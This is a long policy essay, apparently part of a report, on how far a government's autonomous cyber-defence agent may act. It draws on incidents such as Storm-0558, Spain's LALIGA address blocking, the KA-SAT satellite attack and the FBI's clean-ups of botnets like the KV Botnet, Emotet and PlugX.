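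When a user logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a digital pass that it signs with a secret key. The mail service admits anyone whose token has a valid signature. Storm-0558 had somehow obtained a signing key from 2016 and used it to make its own tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how the mail service checked tokens let the group open company and government mailboxes too. It could have entered almost any account in the service, anywhere in the world. It chose 22 organisations and about 500 related personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 e-mails from the State Department alone.

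The State Department noticed the intrusion first, when its security staff detected unusual access to its mail on 15 June. The next day, several alerts they had built from a log of mailbox access went off. They had the log because the department paid for a more expensive licence. The Commerce Department didn't have that licence, and Microsoft told it on 23 June that it was a victim. Microsoft then switched on the fuller logging, but it had never collected those records for earlier weeks. Other logs that Microsoft provided later showed that the intruders had first reached Commerce's data on 6 June.

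Commerce could still act on the layers it controlled, and it suspended the affected mailboxes and collected the users' devices. An autonomous agent could have suspended the mailboxes in seconds, though their owners would have lost access to their e-mail. Changing passwords would probably have achieved nothing, because the intruders weren't using passwords.

State reported the intrusion on 16 June, but only Microsoft could cancel the key, and it did so on 24 June. By then, the intruders had entered at least twelve of State's accounts, though State had known of only six on 19 June. Almost immediately afterwards, Microsoft saw the group trying to get back in with phishing e-mails, which suggested that its tokens had stopped working.

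This doesn't mean State's agent should have had the power to cancel Microsoft's keys, since many other customers depend on the system that uses them. Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer keys in 2021 after a major outage linked to the process, which is why a key from 2016 still worked. Control over the key would also have been of little use to State at first, because nobody there knew that a key was the problem. Microsoft itself first assumed that the group had stolen passwords or taken over devices, and Britain's cyber security agency spent two days collecting victims' devices because of Microsoft's early advice.

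Most of the delay therefore came from working out what had happened, so faster action by the customers would have shortened it only a little. Better evidence might have helped more. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that providers include basic security logs at no extra charge, and a government can also require them in its contracts. Without these logs, an agent authorised to act on a mailbox may be unable to tell that someone else is reading it.

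The investigation also shows how a government can get data from a machine it has no right to enter. The group had rented a server from an American hosting company. The US government served legal papers on the company and had a copy of the server's disk by 21 June, five days after the State Department first contacted Microsoft.

### One address, many websites

Liu and colleagues also describe the "cloud carrier", the company that moves data between customer and provider. Carriers and other network companies serve many customers with the same equipment and often through the same internet address.

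Websites share addresses mainly because of hosting companies and content delivery networks. A content delivery network keeps copies of websites on computers around the world and serves them to visitors. Cloudflare, one of the largest, can put thousands of unrelated sites behind a single address. Each request includes the name of the site the visitor wants, so Cloudflare can tell the sites apart, but blocking the address blocks all of them.

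Spain has tested this on a national scale. In December 2024, a court in Barcelona ordered internet companies to block addresses carrying pirated broadcasts of matches in LALIGA, the country's top football league. The blocks began in February 2025 and usually last from shortly before a match until soon after it.

*Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain*, by OONI, a non-profit that measures internet censorship, covers January to June 2026. Volunteers in Spain ran software that tried to connect to IP addresses. OONI counted an address as blocked if more than 90% of attempts on a network failed within an hour while the address still worked normally from Frankfurt. It then looked up which of 9.2 million popular domain names, such as amnesty.ie, used the blocked addresses.

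During most matches, blocking 4 to 20 addresses within an hour affected more than 400,000 domain names. Over the whole period, the blocks affected 554,507 names and 7,441 addresses. The affected sites included those of the Australian Senate, a court in Bergamo and several branches of Amnesty International. The blocks also cut off an American government site in February, according to TechRadar's *Spain's LaLiga blocks US government's Freedom.gov portal in piracy crackdown*.

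These totals are partly estimates, because OONI began its look-ups only in May and used the first results to work out which sites the earlier blocks had affected. Some domain names also have several addresses, so a site may have remained reachable through one that wasn't blocked. Even if the true figure were half as large, a few blocks would still have affected a very large number of bystanders.

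An agent can't tell from an address how many bystanders share it. One blocked address at the web company Squarespace served 18,592 of the domain names, while 4,286 blocked addresses at Amazon together served 11,647, an average of fewer than three each.

The Spanish internet companies changed only their own equipment, in their own country and on a court's orders. An agent that did the same would satisfy both a consent rule and a territory rule. How many people lose access depends on where in the network the block is. If the ministry blocks a Cloudflare address at its own firewall, its staff temporarily lose access to thousands of websites. If it could order every internet company in A to block that address, the whole country would lose access to them.

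The second kind of block therefore needs a separate limit, even when a government has full legal power over the country's internet companies. An agent could at least look up how many sites share an address, as OONI did, before blocking it. A 2023 paper from the European Union's intellectual property office recommended excluding shared addresses from such blocks altogether. Attackers could exploit that exemption, as some pirates already hide behind Cloudflare. However, Cloudflare can tell its customers apart, so it can cut off one without affecting the others. The agent's best response is usually to report the site to Cloudflare and block the address only at the ministry's own firewall.

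That depends on the company being willing to help quickly. The football league and the network companies have been in dispute since the blocks began. TechRadar's *Cloudflare wants to fix Spain's blocking of illegal football streams* reports that Cloudflare has appealed to Spain's Constitutional Court and that the blocks have also affected payment platforms.

### A satellite network and the German wind turbines

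Harm can spread much further through satellite links than through a shared address. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers disabled much of a broadband service that used the KA-SAT satellite. The European Union blamed Russia in a declaration that the Norwegian foreign ministry republished (Utenriksdepartementet, *EU-erklæring om russiske cyberangrep mot Ukraina*, 2022).

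The satellite belonged to the American company Viasat, but another firm, Skylogic, ran the network on the ground. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) explains that the attackers got in through a misconfigured remote-access device and reached the part of the network that managed customers' modems. From there, they sent legitimate management commands to a large number of modems at once. The commands overwrote data in the modems' memory, so the modems could no longer connect.

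*Rethinking Satellite Cybersecurity* (2023), a study of attacks on satellite systems, reports that an attack aimed mainly at Ukrainian military communications disabled about 40,000 modems across Europe. Some of the modems were in wind turbines. Reuters' *Satellite outage knocks out thousands of Enercon's wind turbines* (2022) reported that the German manufacturer Enercon had lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 turbines in central Europe, totalling 11 gigawatts of capacity.

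The turbines kept running automatically, and Germany's cyber security agency expected no effect on the stability of the power grid. But repairs were slow. Viasat found that a factory reset could fully restore the modems, but it shipped nearly 30,000 new ones because that was often quicker. Enercon's technicians had to replace hardware in the turbines themselves. By 19 April, almost eight weeks after the attack, more than 95 per cent of the turbines were back online, according to Enercon's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online following disruption*.

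pv magazine's *Satellite cyber attack paralyzes 11GW of German wind turbines* (2022) reports that the turbines communicated through a company called Euroskypark, which used the KA-SAT satellite network. A wind farm's owner therefore had little reason to think about KA-SAT. Viasat sold its service wholesale and seldom dealt with end users, so an agent at Viasat or Skylogic could have reached a modem inside a German turbine without any indication that it was in a turbine.

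That morning, some modems in Ukraine were flooding the network with traffic, and others joined in while staff were forcing the first ones offline. Such an agent could have disconnected the modems much faster. But if it had authority to send any management command to any modem, a single mistake could have done what the attackers did. The network's operator may well have had its customers' permission to manage their modems, so consent wouldn't have prevented such a mistake.

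A narrower permission would have been safer. It could have let the agent refuse a modem's connection, which staff can reverse remotely, but not overwrite the modem's memory, which may take a visit to each turbine to repair. It could also have required a person's approval to disconnect more than, say, a hundred modems in an hour. Both limits restrict what the agent does rather than where it acts, since the network and modems would be the same in every case.

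An attack on one service that uses a satellite doesn't always affect the others. Viasat separated the government customers that it managed directly from its consumer service, and the attack didn't affect them. A state that uses shared infrastructure can sometimes reduce its exposure by paying for that kind of separation, much as it can rent a whole computer instead of a virtual machine.

### What zero trust changes

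Many security engineers would say that looking for the edge of a state's networks is out of date. Organisations used to protect a perimeter with firewalls and trust whatever was inside it. Under an approach called zero trust, they no longer trust a user or device just because it is inside the perimeter.

In *Zero Trust Architecture*, written for NIST, Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) argue that a modern organisation has no single, easily identified perimeter, because it may have several internal networks, branch offices, staff who work from home and cloud services. A perimeter also gives poor protection, because an attacker who gets past it can move freely from machine to machine. Rose and colleagues therefore assume that an attacker is already inside, and that the organisation's own equipment is no more trustworthy than anyone else's. Each time a person or program requests data or a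 service, the system should check who is asking, what condition their device is in and whether they need the access.

Zero trust is about which requests a system should accept, while the limit on an agent is about which systems the agent may change. Zero trust is a good argument against trusting a laptop merely because it is plugged in at the ministry, but it doesn't show that the ministry lacks authority over the laptop. If an intruder takes over the laptop, the ministry should stop trusting it but can still isolate it. A consultant's computer may pass every check and get access to the ministry's files, but that doesn't entitle the ministry's agent to wipe it.

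Zero trust also depends on an organisation knowing what it owns. Rose and colleagues include identifying the organisation's assets among the first steps in introducing zero trust. They expect most organisations to keep some perimeter defences alongside the new checks.

But the argument does rule out drawing the limit at the firewall. If a ministry told its agent to treat every address behind its firewall as internal, the agent would wrongly include a visitor's phone on the office wireless network and exclude the ministry's rented mail server. A later guide, NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, is for organisations whose resources are spread across their own premises and several clouds, where such an instruction would cause errors even more often.

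Zero trust can also help enforce a better limit. Rose and colleagues apply their checks to programs as well as people, so an organisation can check the agent's requests too. The mail server could let the agent disable an account but not delete one, even if the agent had decided that deletion was necessary. This works only on systems that perform the check. A household router in country C has no record of what A's ministry allows its agent to do, so nothing on the router would stop the agent.

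Checking every request also doesn't help much if an attacker controls the system that issues access tokens. In 2023, Microsoft's mail service checked tokens forged by the hacking group Storm-0558 and accepted them.

### Permission for an action on a layer

The rule can still be based on the word "own" if the word refers to particular actions on particular layers. The ministry's agent may act alone if the action doesn't interfere with anyone else's use of shared infrastructure, and either the ministry controls the layer or the provider accepts that action from its tenants. The agent may disable an account in a rented e-mail service, but not restart the service. It may use the provider's software to disconnect the ministry's virtual machine, but not switch off the physical computer it runs on.

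Large cloud providers already make customers specify which accounts may perform which actions on which resources, so much of the detail needed for a boundary based on permissions exists before anyone installs an agent. Such a boundary is still far more complicated than a line around a network, because one rented server might need dozens of permissions and the provider may change the service a month later. A list of whole machines would be shorter, but it would have to include or exclude the rented server as a unit. Including it would appear to give the agent authority over other tenants' computing, while excluding it would require the ministry to involve a person before disabling an account on its own mail system.

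The objection that the layers aren't independent is harder to answer. An intruder in the hypervisor or the provider's identity system can undo whatever the agent does higher up, and may be able to feed the agent false information. The ministry would still have authority over its accounts, but disabling one might not keep the intruder out. The provider has to defend the lower layers, and the ministry's contract should require it to alert the ministry to any problem it finds there.

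The same contract determines how much of the server counts as the ministry's own. If the ministry moves its email from a virtual machine to a managed email service, its agent can no longer isolate or rebuild the server. Staff may notice no difference, and the officials who approve the move to save money may not realise that it also changes what the agent can defend.

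## Hijacked machines: botnets and compromised intermediaries

A ministry can agree by contract what its agent may change on a rented server, but it has no contract with the households whose routers an attacker used to reach its mail. The ministry's logs show the routers' IP addresses, not the attacker's, so an agent that attacks the address it sees will hit a bystander.

### How an attack comes through somebody else's machine

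Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, hid its intrusions into American networks behind hundreds of hijacked home and small-office routers known as the KV Botnet. The FBI's December 2023 *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* explains how the botnet worked.

The attackers probably chose these routers because they were old and their makers no longer fixed security flaws. Malware connected each router to other infected routers and to the computers that relayed orders. To break into a victim's network, the attackers could make a router download a program that opened an encrypted tunnel. Their traffic entered the tunnel from China and left with the household's IP address, so it looked like ordinary local traffic if the router was near the intended victim. Restarting the router would have removed the malware, but the owners had no reason to restart a router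 that still worked, and the attackers could infect it again afterwards.

The servers that pass on orders may belong to bystanders too. Emotet was a botnet that criminals used to put other malware, such as ransomware, on infected computers. In a sworn FBI statement, *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means*, Newman (2021) describes three tiers of Emotet servers. The criminals rented the upper two. The lowest tier consisted mostly of hijacked web servers whose owners seemed unaware of the hijacking. About every fifteen minutes, an infected computer tried dozens of these servers in turn, and they forwarded its messages upwards. A defender who traced the orders back one step would usually have found another victim.

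Sometimes the owner of the intermediary is also a target. From at least 2024, Russian military intelligence changed the settings of TP-Link routers so that they looked up website addresses on Russian-controlled servers. The Justice Department said in April 2026 that the Russians hijacked routers indiscriminately and then used software to pick out traffic that interested them. For selected targets, their servers gave a false address for services such as Outlook's web mail, which let them collect passwords from people using the router. According to iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies*, Britain's cyber security agency found that the attackers ran the false look-up service on rented virtual servers.

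### Whose machine it is after a hijacking

A hijacked home router still belongs to the household. The 2018 American military doctrine is partly consistent with this, since it doesn't count a router as enemy-controlled while the household can still direct it.

The FBI told the court that the owner's innocence "makes no difference" to whether officers may search a hijacked router. It cited a 1978 Supreme Court decision that police may search an innocent person's property if it probably holds evidence of a crime. But it accepted that deleting the malware would interfere with the owner's possession of the router, which is why it needed a warrant. The hijacking therefore gave the government a reason to ask a judge for access, but the router was still outside the government's own networks.

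In the opposite case, which is common, an attacker controls a state's own machine, such as the ministry's laptop. Newman lists federal, state, local and tribal government networks among Emotet's victims, and a Chinese group called Mustang Panda broke into several European governments between 2021 and 2023. Such a machine still belongs to the state, and the state's agent may usually isolate it but should no longer trust it.

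If the agent runs partly on the laptop, the attacker could also steal the agent's password and use its permissions on every other machine inside the limit. The agent should therefore refuse orders from the laptop.

A hijacked government machine also looks hostile to everybody else. If the attacker uses the ministry's laptop to break into a bank in country C, the attack will appear in the bank's logs to come from A's government. A defensive agent in C might then try to delete the malware from the laptop. Few governments would welcome that, even if the repair were done well. But a government that lets its own agent clean foreign machines, on the grounds that they are dangerous and their owners would benefit, will find it hard to object when a foreign agent does the same to its ministries.

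### One American warrant for many districts

In most cases, American judges could once issue search warrants only for property in their own district. The country has 94 federal districts, and a botnet may have machines in all of them. The rule also caused problems when nobody knew where a computer was. Courthouse News reported that a Texas judge refused in 2013 to let the government search the computer of an unidentified hacker whose IP address pointed to a foreign country.

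An amendment to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, in force since December 2016, deals with both problems. One part covers computers whose location somebody has hidden by technical means. The other, Rule 41(b)(6)(B), is for botnets. A judge in any district where activities related to the crime may have occurred can issue one warrant for remote access to machines elsewhere, if three conditions hold:

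- the investigation concerns the federal crime of damaging computers without authorisation
- the machines are computers that somebody has damaged in this way
- they are in five or more districts.

An infection counts as damage because it impairs the machine's integrity. The committee that drafted the change expected investigators to install software on large numbers of victims' computers under a single warrant. Senator Ron Wyden tried to block the change because it would let one judge authorise the government to hack thousands of people who had done nothing wrong.

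The amendment governs which judge may issue a warrant. The government still has to show probable cause, and it must make reasonable efforts to notify the people whose machines it searched. The judge doesn't need a complete list of those machines. The KV Botnet warrant, for example, covered American routers of two makes that carried the malware, and described how the FBI would find them. A warrant of this kind lasts at most 14 days, so a longer clean-up requires more than one.

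### The clean-ups compared

Governments have now cleaned strangers' machines often enough to give some idea of the risks.

| Operation | Legal authority | Machines and location | What changed on them | Testing beforehand | Side effects and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange web shells, April 2021 | US warrant, Texas | Hundreds of mail servers in the US | The FBI copied and deleted one group's web shells | On an FBI server, with a briefing to an outside expert | No damage reported; other malware and the original flaws remained |
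| Emotet, January to April 2021 | German criminal procedure, with US warrants as a precaution | Roughly a million computers worldwide | A police file cut them off from the criminals and later uninstalled Emotet | Not described in the US affidavit | Other malware remained |
| KV Botnet, from December 2023 | US warrant, Texas | Hundreds of routers in the US | The FBI deleted the malware and changed settings to prevent reinfection | On every Cisco and NetGear type the FBI had found in the botnet | No effect on legitimate files or functions in tests; the attackers tried to rebuild |
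| PlugX, August 2024 to January 2025 | Nine US warrants, Pennsylvania | About 4,258 computers and networks in the US | The malware deleted itself on command | The FBI tested the command | No effect on legitimate functions reported; infected USB sticks remained |
| Russian-hijacked routers, April 2026 | US court authorisation, Pennsylvania | TP-Link routers in more than 23 US states | The FBI restored the look-up settings and blocked the attackers' way in | On the affected hardware and its built-in software | No effect on normal functions reported |

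Another operation followed in November 2026. The Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) reports that officials removed the Gootloader malware from over 100 servers, including hijacked WordPress sites, and seized American domain names the criminals used. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018. The non-profit Shadowserver Foundation worked with internet companies and national response teams to identify other infected systems and notify their owners. Cleaning the few machines that spread malware and warning the owners of the rest is far less intrusive than cleaning every infected machine.

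#### Using the attackers' own way in

In most of these operations, officials used the attackers' own tools. The Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021) includes the FBI's plan for Exchange mail servers infected with web shells, which are small programs that let an intruder control a server through a web page. FBI staff would enter each web shell's password, copy the program as evidence, and then send a command through it to delete only the web shell file.

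The KV Botnet and PlugX clean-ups likewise relied on commands already built into the malware. In the April 2026 operation, according to iTnews, the FBI got into the routers the same way the Russians had. An earlier operation against Russian intelligence, which the Justice Department announced in 2024, used the criminals' Moobot malware to delete files from hijacked routers. It also made changes to the routers' firewall rules that the owners could reverse.

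This approach reduces the risk of affecting the wrong machine. The FBI explained that a router without the KV malware couldn't receive or respond to its commands, so a command sent to a mistyped address would have no effect. The approach doesn't keep the operation within a state's borders, because an infected router in C would respond to the commands just as one in Texas would.

For PlugX, the FBI therefore added a location check. French police had gained access to the server that infected computers contacted for instructions. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* describes how the server would first request each computer's IP address, then send the delete command only to computers in the United States. The affidavit also states that an IP address reveals a computer's location only "within limits". A laptop in Lyon that connects through an American company's private network may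 appear to be in the United States, so an operation meant only for computers there could still reach a few foreign ones.

#### What the repairs left behind

The tests seem to have worked, but partly because the FBI attempted so little. The Justice Department (2021) acknowledged that the FBI did not patch the flaws in the Exchange servers or look for anything else the intruders had installed. An owner who hears that the FBI has cleaned a server may wrongly conclude that it is safe.

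PlugX shows what a fuller repair would involve. It spread through USB sticks, hiding the user's files in a folder and putting a copy of itself in their place. Aimé and Meslay (2024), in *Unplugging PlugX*, worked out two ways to remove it. The malware's built-in delete command needs only one reply from the server, but it leaves any USB stick infected, and that stick can reinfect the computer. The other method takes six replies and sends a new program that also cleans any stick plugged in at the time. They called this method "very intrusive" because it rearranges the stick's folders and deletes files that the malware had gathered to steal. Those files might be the owner's best evidence of what the spies were after. The FBI chose the simpler command, and the Justice Department reported no effect on the computers' legitimate functions.

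A clean-up may not last. Lumen's *KV-botnet* describes the attackers' attempt to rebuild after the FBI began deleting their malware, including a burst of attacks on NetGear firewalls. Lumen, which runs a large internet network, blocked traffic to the botnet's new infrastructure in early January 2024, which it could do on its own equipment without accessing anyone's router.

#### Emotet and the delayed uninstall

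The Emotet operation reached further than the others. German police had access to some of the servers the criminals rented, and replaced a malware update on them with their own file. Infected computers around the world downloaded it as a normal update. The file changed the malware's encryption keys and replaced its list of servers with police servers that passed nothing on. Investigators had identified about 1.6 million computers that seemed to have been infected at some point between April 2020 and January 2021, including over 45,000 in the United States that were infected at the time.

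American officials had not placed the file, but they obtained warrants in case a court decided that they were acting jointly with the foreign police. By 19 February 2021, only about 2,000 American computers had received the file, because a computer had to be switched on and contact the right server to get it.

The file also contained an uninstaller set for 25 April. Hasherezade and Segura, who analysed the file, found that it behaved differently if it ran before that date. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* explains that each computer's own clock triggered the uninstaller, and that the police had cited the need to collect evidence from the malware in the meantime. WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021) put the number of remaining infections at about a million. The uninstaller stopped Emotet from running but left behind some of its files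 and any other malware it had installed.

Newman's affidavit describes the new keys and server list but doesn't mention the uninstaller, and WaterISAC noted some uncertainty about whether the removal covered American computers. The warrant Newman requested would have let officials distribute the file for 14 days from 22 February, so it would have expired weeks before the uninstaller ran. An agent that can leave instructions on a machine to run later needs permission that covers both the day it sends them and the day they take effect.

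German critics argued that the police had exceeded their powers. A 2026 bill in the Bundestag, the German parliament, would give the federal police forces clear powers to avert cyber attacks, which suggests that the government also saw a need for a firmer legal basis.

#### Acting on the command servers instead

Officials can often disrupt a botnet without changing its victims' machines. In March 2026, they attacked the command infrastructure of four botnets, whose largest floods of traffic had reached about 30 terabits per second, according to the Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. The victims' devices may remain infected, but the attackers can't control them without finding another way to reach them.

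This is harder if there is no central server. Computers in the Sality botnet, active since at least 2003, passed orders directly to one another. In *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, Martin (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike and its partners exploited that design to cut off more than 15,000 infected computers from their controllers. A CrowdStrike researcher called it the company's most complex botnet takeover. An agent would probably be unable to improvise such an operation safely during an attack.

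### Japan's law on foreign servers

The American clean-ups targeted machines in the United States. Japan has gone further by passing a law that lets its officials enter servers abroad.

Japan's Active Cyber Defence law of 16 May 2025 allows the police and the Self-Defense Forces (the military) to access a server that attackers are using and neutralise the threat, for example by deleting a harmful program. They can act before damage occurs if there are signs that a serious attack is coming. The law also lets the government analyse communications data, requires some companies to share information, and creates new cyber security institutions.

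Officials normally need advance approval from an independent oversight commission to access a server, but if there is no time, they may act first and inform the commission afterwards. They must also consult the foreign minister before acting on a server abroad, and the military needs an order from the prime minister. The law does not require the consent of the server's owner or the foreign government.

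Japan's active cyber defence law is coming into force in stages. Jiji Press' *Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations in Oct* (2026) reports that the cabinet chose 1 October 2026 as the date for beginning operations. The power to use communications data may take longer. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Japan's New Active Cyber Defense Law* expected it to take effect within two and a half years. Baker McKenzie's *Japan's New Active Cyber Defense Law* gives 2027 as the year the law takes full effect.

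Officials will look for hostile servers using technical data such as IP addresses and traffic patterns, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan's New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture*. This method can find a machine that is taking part in an attack, but is less good at showing whether its owner is a criminal or a business whose website has been hijacked. The people who approve the operation have to consider that question, which is a good reason to keep the urgent exception rare. If an autonomous agent could use the exception, it might treat nearly every case as urgent, because attacks move in seconds and the commission takes longer to act.

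### A worm that repaired computers

In August 2003, a worm called Blaster began spreading through a flaw in Windows. A week later, another worm, Welchia, entered computers through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, tried to download Microsoft's patch, restarted the computer and looked for more machines to fix. It was programmed to delete itself in 2004.

Welchia found new machines by sending short test messages to huge numbers of addresses and seeing which replied. Thousands of copies doing this at once overwhelmed many networks. The worm disrupted the US Navy and Marine Corps intranet and Air Canada's check-in desks, and in September it brought down the State Department's system for checking the names of visa applicants. Many of the affected organisations would have welcomed the repair it carried, but they could have installed it themselves without losing their networks.

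Welchia would have been useful on one computer. The damage came mostly from the number of copies and how fast they searched for other machines, and nobody could send them all a command to stop. An effects rule that assessed each repair separately could therefore allow many individually harmless repairs that together cause a disaster. The rule also needs to limit total repairs, like the hourly cap for the satellite modems, and pause them if any machine fails to come back online.

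The PlugX operation avoided this problem because infected computers contacted the server by themselves, and the server only replied. The server didn't copy itself or search for anything, and officials could stop the operation by switching off that one machine.

### MonsterMind and the return strike

Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who leaked many of its documents, described a more aggressive kind of automation to the journalist James Bamford in *Wired* in August 2014. He alleged that an NSA programme called MonsterMind would look for patterns of foreign cyber attacks in internet traffic and block the attacks automatically, and that it could also strike back with no human involved. Snowden's account is still the main public evidence for the programme, so it isn't clear whether the NSA built the part that would strike back.

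Snowden's warning doesn't depend on whether it did. Attackers route their traffic through other countries, so a program that counterattacked would often hit an innocent intermediary. He gave the example of an attack from China disguised to look as if it came from Russia, which could lead the United States to strike a Russian hospital.

In the ministry's case, such a program would identify the two home routers as the source and attack them. An attacker who knew about the program could route a minor attack through a hospital or a rival government to make the ministry's agent damage their systems. A block at the ministry's own firewall relies on the same faulty identification, but a mistake there does little harm, so weak evidence of who is attacking can be enough.

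### Would the owners have agreed?

People sometimes presume consent when the benefit is plain and there is no time to ask. A neighbour might break a window to turn off a burst pipe in an empty house, and doctors operate on unconscious patients. The same reasoning would justify an agent deleting malware from a stranger's router.

Owners do seem to need the help. After a month of public warnings about the Exchange servers, hundreds of web shells remained, and the FBI thought most victims were unlikely to remove them because the files were hard to find or the victims lacked the skill. Leaving malware alone is also risky even when its creators have lost interest, because a criminal could take control of it. Aimé and Meslay's company, Sekoia, took over the abandoned address of a PlugX command server for seven dollars, and over six months computers at 2.5 million addresses contacted it for orders.

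But American officials haven't had to rely on this argument. SearchSecurity's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers* reports that the FBI didn't inform the owners or get their consent. The FBI acted under a warrant, which would have been valid even if every owner had refused.

It was also sometimes possible to ask owners first. The FBI notified PlugX victims afterwards through their internet companies, which could presumably have passed on a question beforehand. The FBI's better reason for not asking was secrecy, because publicity might have led the hackers to change the malware before the FBI could delete it. That is a fair reason to act first, but the neighbour acted without asking only because he couldn't reach the owner.

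#### Damage that nobody foresees

An owner who would agree to a harmless repair might not agree to a risky one, and outsiders can't be sure which they are offering. Testing a router model won't reveal that an elderly resident's alarm depends on a particular router. Some owners have reasons to leave the malware in place. A company's security team may be watching an intruder to learn what he wants, and a sudden deletion would warn him. The FBI's copies of the web shells would preserve some evidence in such a case, but the team would lose the chance to keep watching him.

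An owner's answer can also depend on who is asking. Mustang Panda's victims included groups of Chinese dissidents worldwide. They would probably be glad to lose the malware, but some might not want any government's software on their computers, even briefly. A presumption based on what most owners want will be wrong for some, who may be the people with the most to lose.

Reversible repairs make a mistake less serious. In the April 2026 operation, owners could undo the changes by pressing the router's reset button or restoring the settings themselves. This lets them reject a repair afterwards, provided the notice reaches them and they understand it. But undoing a repair can't bring back an intruder that the security team was watching.

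#### Owners in other countries

Even if a household in C actually consents to A's agent entering its router, it can't waive any objection C's government has under C's law or the law of sovereignty.

PlugX is the best test of this because the infected computers were in more than 170 countries. Sekoia could technically have sent the delete command to all of them. SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses* reports that Sekoia instead took the question to national response teams and police forces because of the legal implications. Aimé and Meslay proposed "sovereign disinfection", in which each country's authorities would decide whether to clean the machines on their own networks, using a tool from Sekoia.

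Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* reports that PlugX clean-ups took place in only ten countries, with 59,475 payloads sent to 5,539 IP addresses. Sekoia had been seeing 90,000 to 100,000 addresses a day. With so few countries taking part, an agent can't safely presume that other governments would agree, although some may have lacked a legal basis or never got round to it rather than objected. The scheme was also slow. Sekoia took over the control server's address in September 2023 and announced the results in December 2024.

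Presumed consent is a good argument to put to a parliament or a court, which can weigh it against the risks and set conditions. But an agent should not use it to authorise itself, because its only limit would then be its own opinion of what the machines' owners want.

### Which steps software could take alone

The table applies the three rules to the steps in these operations. It assumes that the agent belongs to A's government.

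| Step | Consent rule | Territory rule | Effects rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an infected machine's address at the ministry's firewall | Yes | Yes, if the firewall is in A | Yes, unless many others share the address |
| Tell the internet company or another country's response team | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run a seized command server that receives infected machines' messages but sends no orders | Yes, if the agent has lawful authority over the server | Yes, if the server is in A and A's law allows it | Usually |
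| Send malware its own delete command | Only to machines whose owners have agreed | Only to machines in A, if A's law or a court allows it | Only if people have tested and approved that command, and capped the number of machines |
| Change a router's settings to prevent reinfection | The same | The same | The same, and the owner must be able to undo it |
| Send a new program to clean or repair the machine | The same | The same | Usually needs a person, because the effects are harder to foresee |
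| Strike back at the apparent source | No | Only in A, and only if A's law allows it | No, because the source is probably a bystander |

The consent rule would have forbidden nearly every clean-up in this history, because the FBI and the German police didn't ask the owners of the hijacked machines for permission. It would allow such clean-ups only if the owners or their internet companies had agreed to them beforehand.

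Under the territory rule, an agent could do roughly what the FBI did, if A's law gave it the authority. But a judge approved each American operation, and approved the PlugX operation nine times. If A required a warrant for every operation, a person would still have to make each decision, and the agent could only carry it out. A's parliament could instead authorise a class of repairs in advance, but it would then have to trust the agent to recognise which machines and repairs belonged to that class.

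The effects rule allows the most abroad, but only for commands that people have already studied. Much of the PlugX operation was probably automatic, as Coreflood was. Officials chose and tested one command, and the warrant let them send it whenever an infected American computer made contact, day or night. Attackers may interfere, however. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* reports that attackers tried and failed to stop a 2024 FBI operation against another Chinese botnet, which had more than 200,000 devices worldwide. If the machines behave differently from those in the tests, the agent should stop and call someone.

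The agent can block the two hijacked routers in the ministry's case and report both infections to the internet companies. It can also send the evidence about the router in country C to that country's response team, which may be able to clean the router with a tested command under its own law.

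## Writing the limit precisely enough for a machine to apply

For the attack on the ministry's mail, readers have a table showing who owns each router, but the ministry's agent has only an address in a log and must work out within seconds whether it may act on the machine at that address. It needs a scope list, a machine-readable record of the systems it may act on. People can settle the hard questions about consent, territory and harm when they write the list, so the software only has to look up the answer. But the list must still be correct when the agent uses it.

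### What a scope list contains

Since the agent's permissions apply to particular actions, each entry has to name the actions as well as the machine. The entry for the ministry's mail server might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | The provider's number for the virtual machine and the ministry's cloud account, with the address and certificate as cross-checks |
| Owner and operator | The provider owns it; the ministry runs it as tenant |
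| Who gave permission | The ministry's head of IT, under the contract with the provider |
| Location | A data centre in B |
| Actions the agent may take alone | Disable an account, end a session, block an address |
| Actions that need a person | Shut down the server, delete mail |
| Last confirmed | 02:00 today |
| Expires | 02:00 tomorrow, unless somebody or something confirms it again |
| Whom to call | The duty officer |

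All three rules can use this format. A consent rule relies mostly on the row about permission, and a territory rule on the location. An effects rule relies on the two rows about actions, much as SecODD relies on its permitted combinations.

A lawyer and an engineer could probably fill in most of the rows in an afternoon. The identity and the time of the last confirmation are harder to keep accurate because the network keeps changing.

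### The American authorization boundary

The US government already requires its agencies to draw a line around each computer system. Circular A-130, a 2016 directive from the White House budget office (OMB), calls this line an authorization boundary. It encloses all the components that one official authorises, and leaves out any connected system that has its own authorisation. That official accepts the risk of running everything inside the line. NIST uses the same definition of the boundary in SP 800-37, its guide to managing security risk.

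This is a promising start for a scope list because somebody has taken responsibility for each component by name. The boundary can also include components the government doesn't own, so a rented server needn't be a special case.

But each boundary surrounds one system, and a large department may have hundreds. The passport office's database is authorised separately, so it is outside the tax office's boundary even though both belong to the same state. "A state's own networks" would include all of these boundaries, with many different officials responsible for them. An agent that followed an intruder from the tax office into the passport office would need permission from the official responsible for the passport office's system, which the two offices could arrange beforehand.

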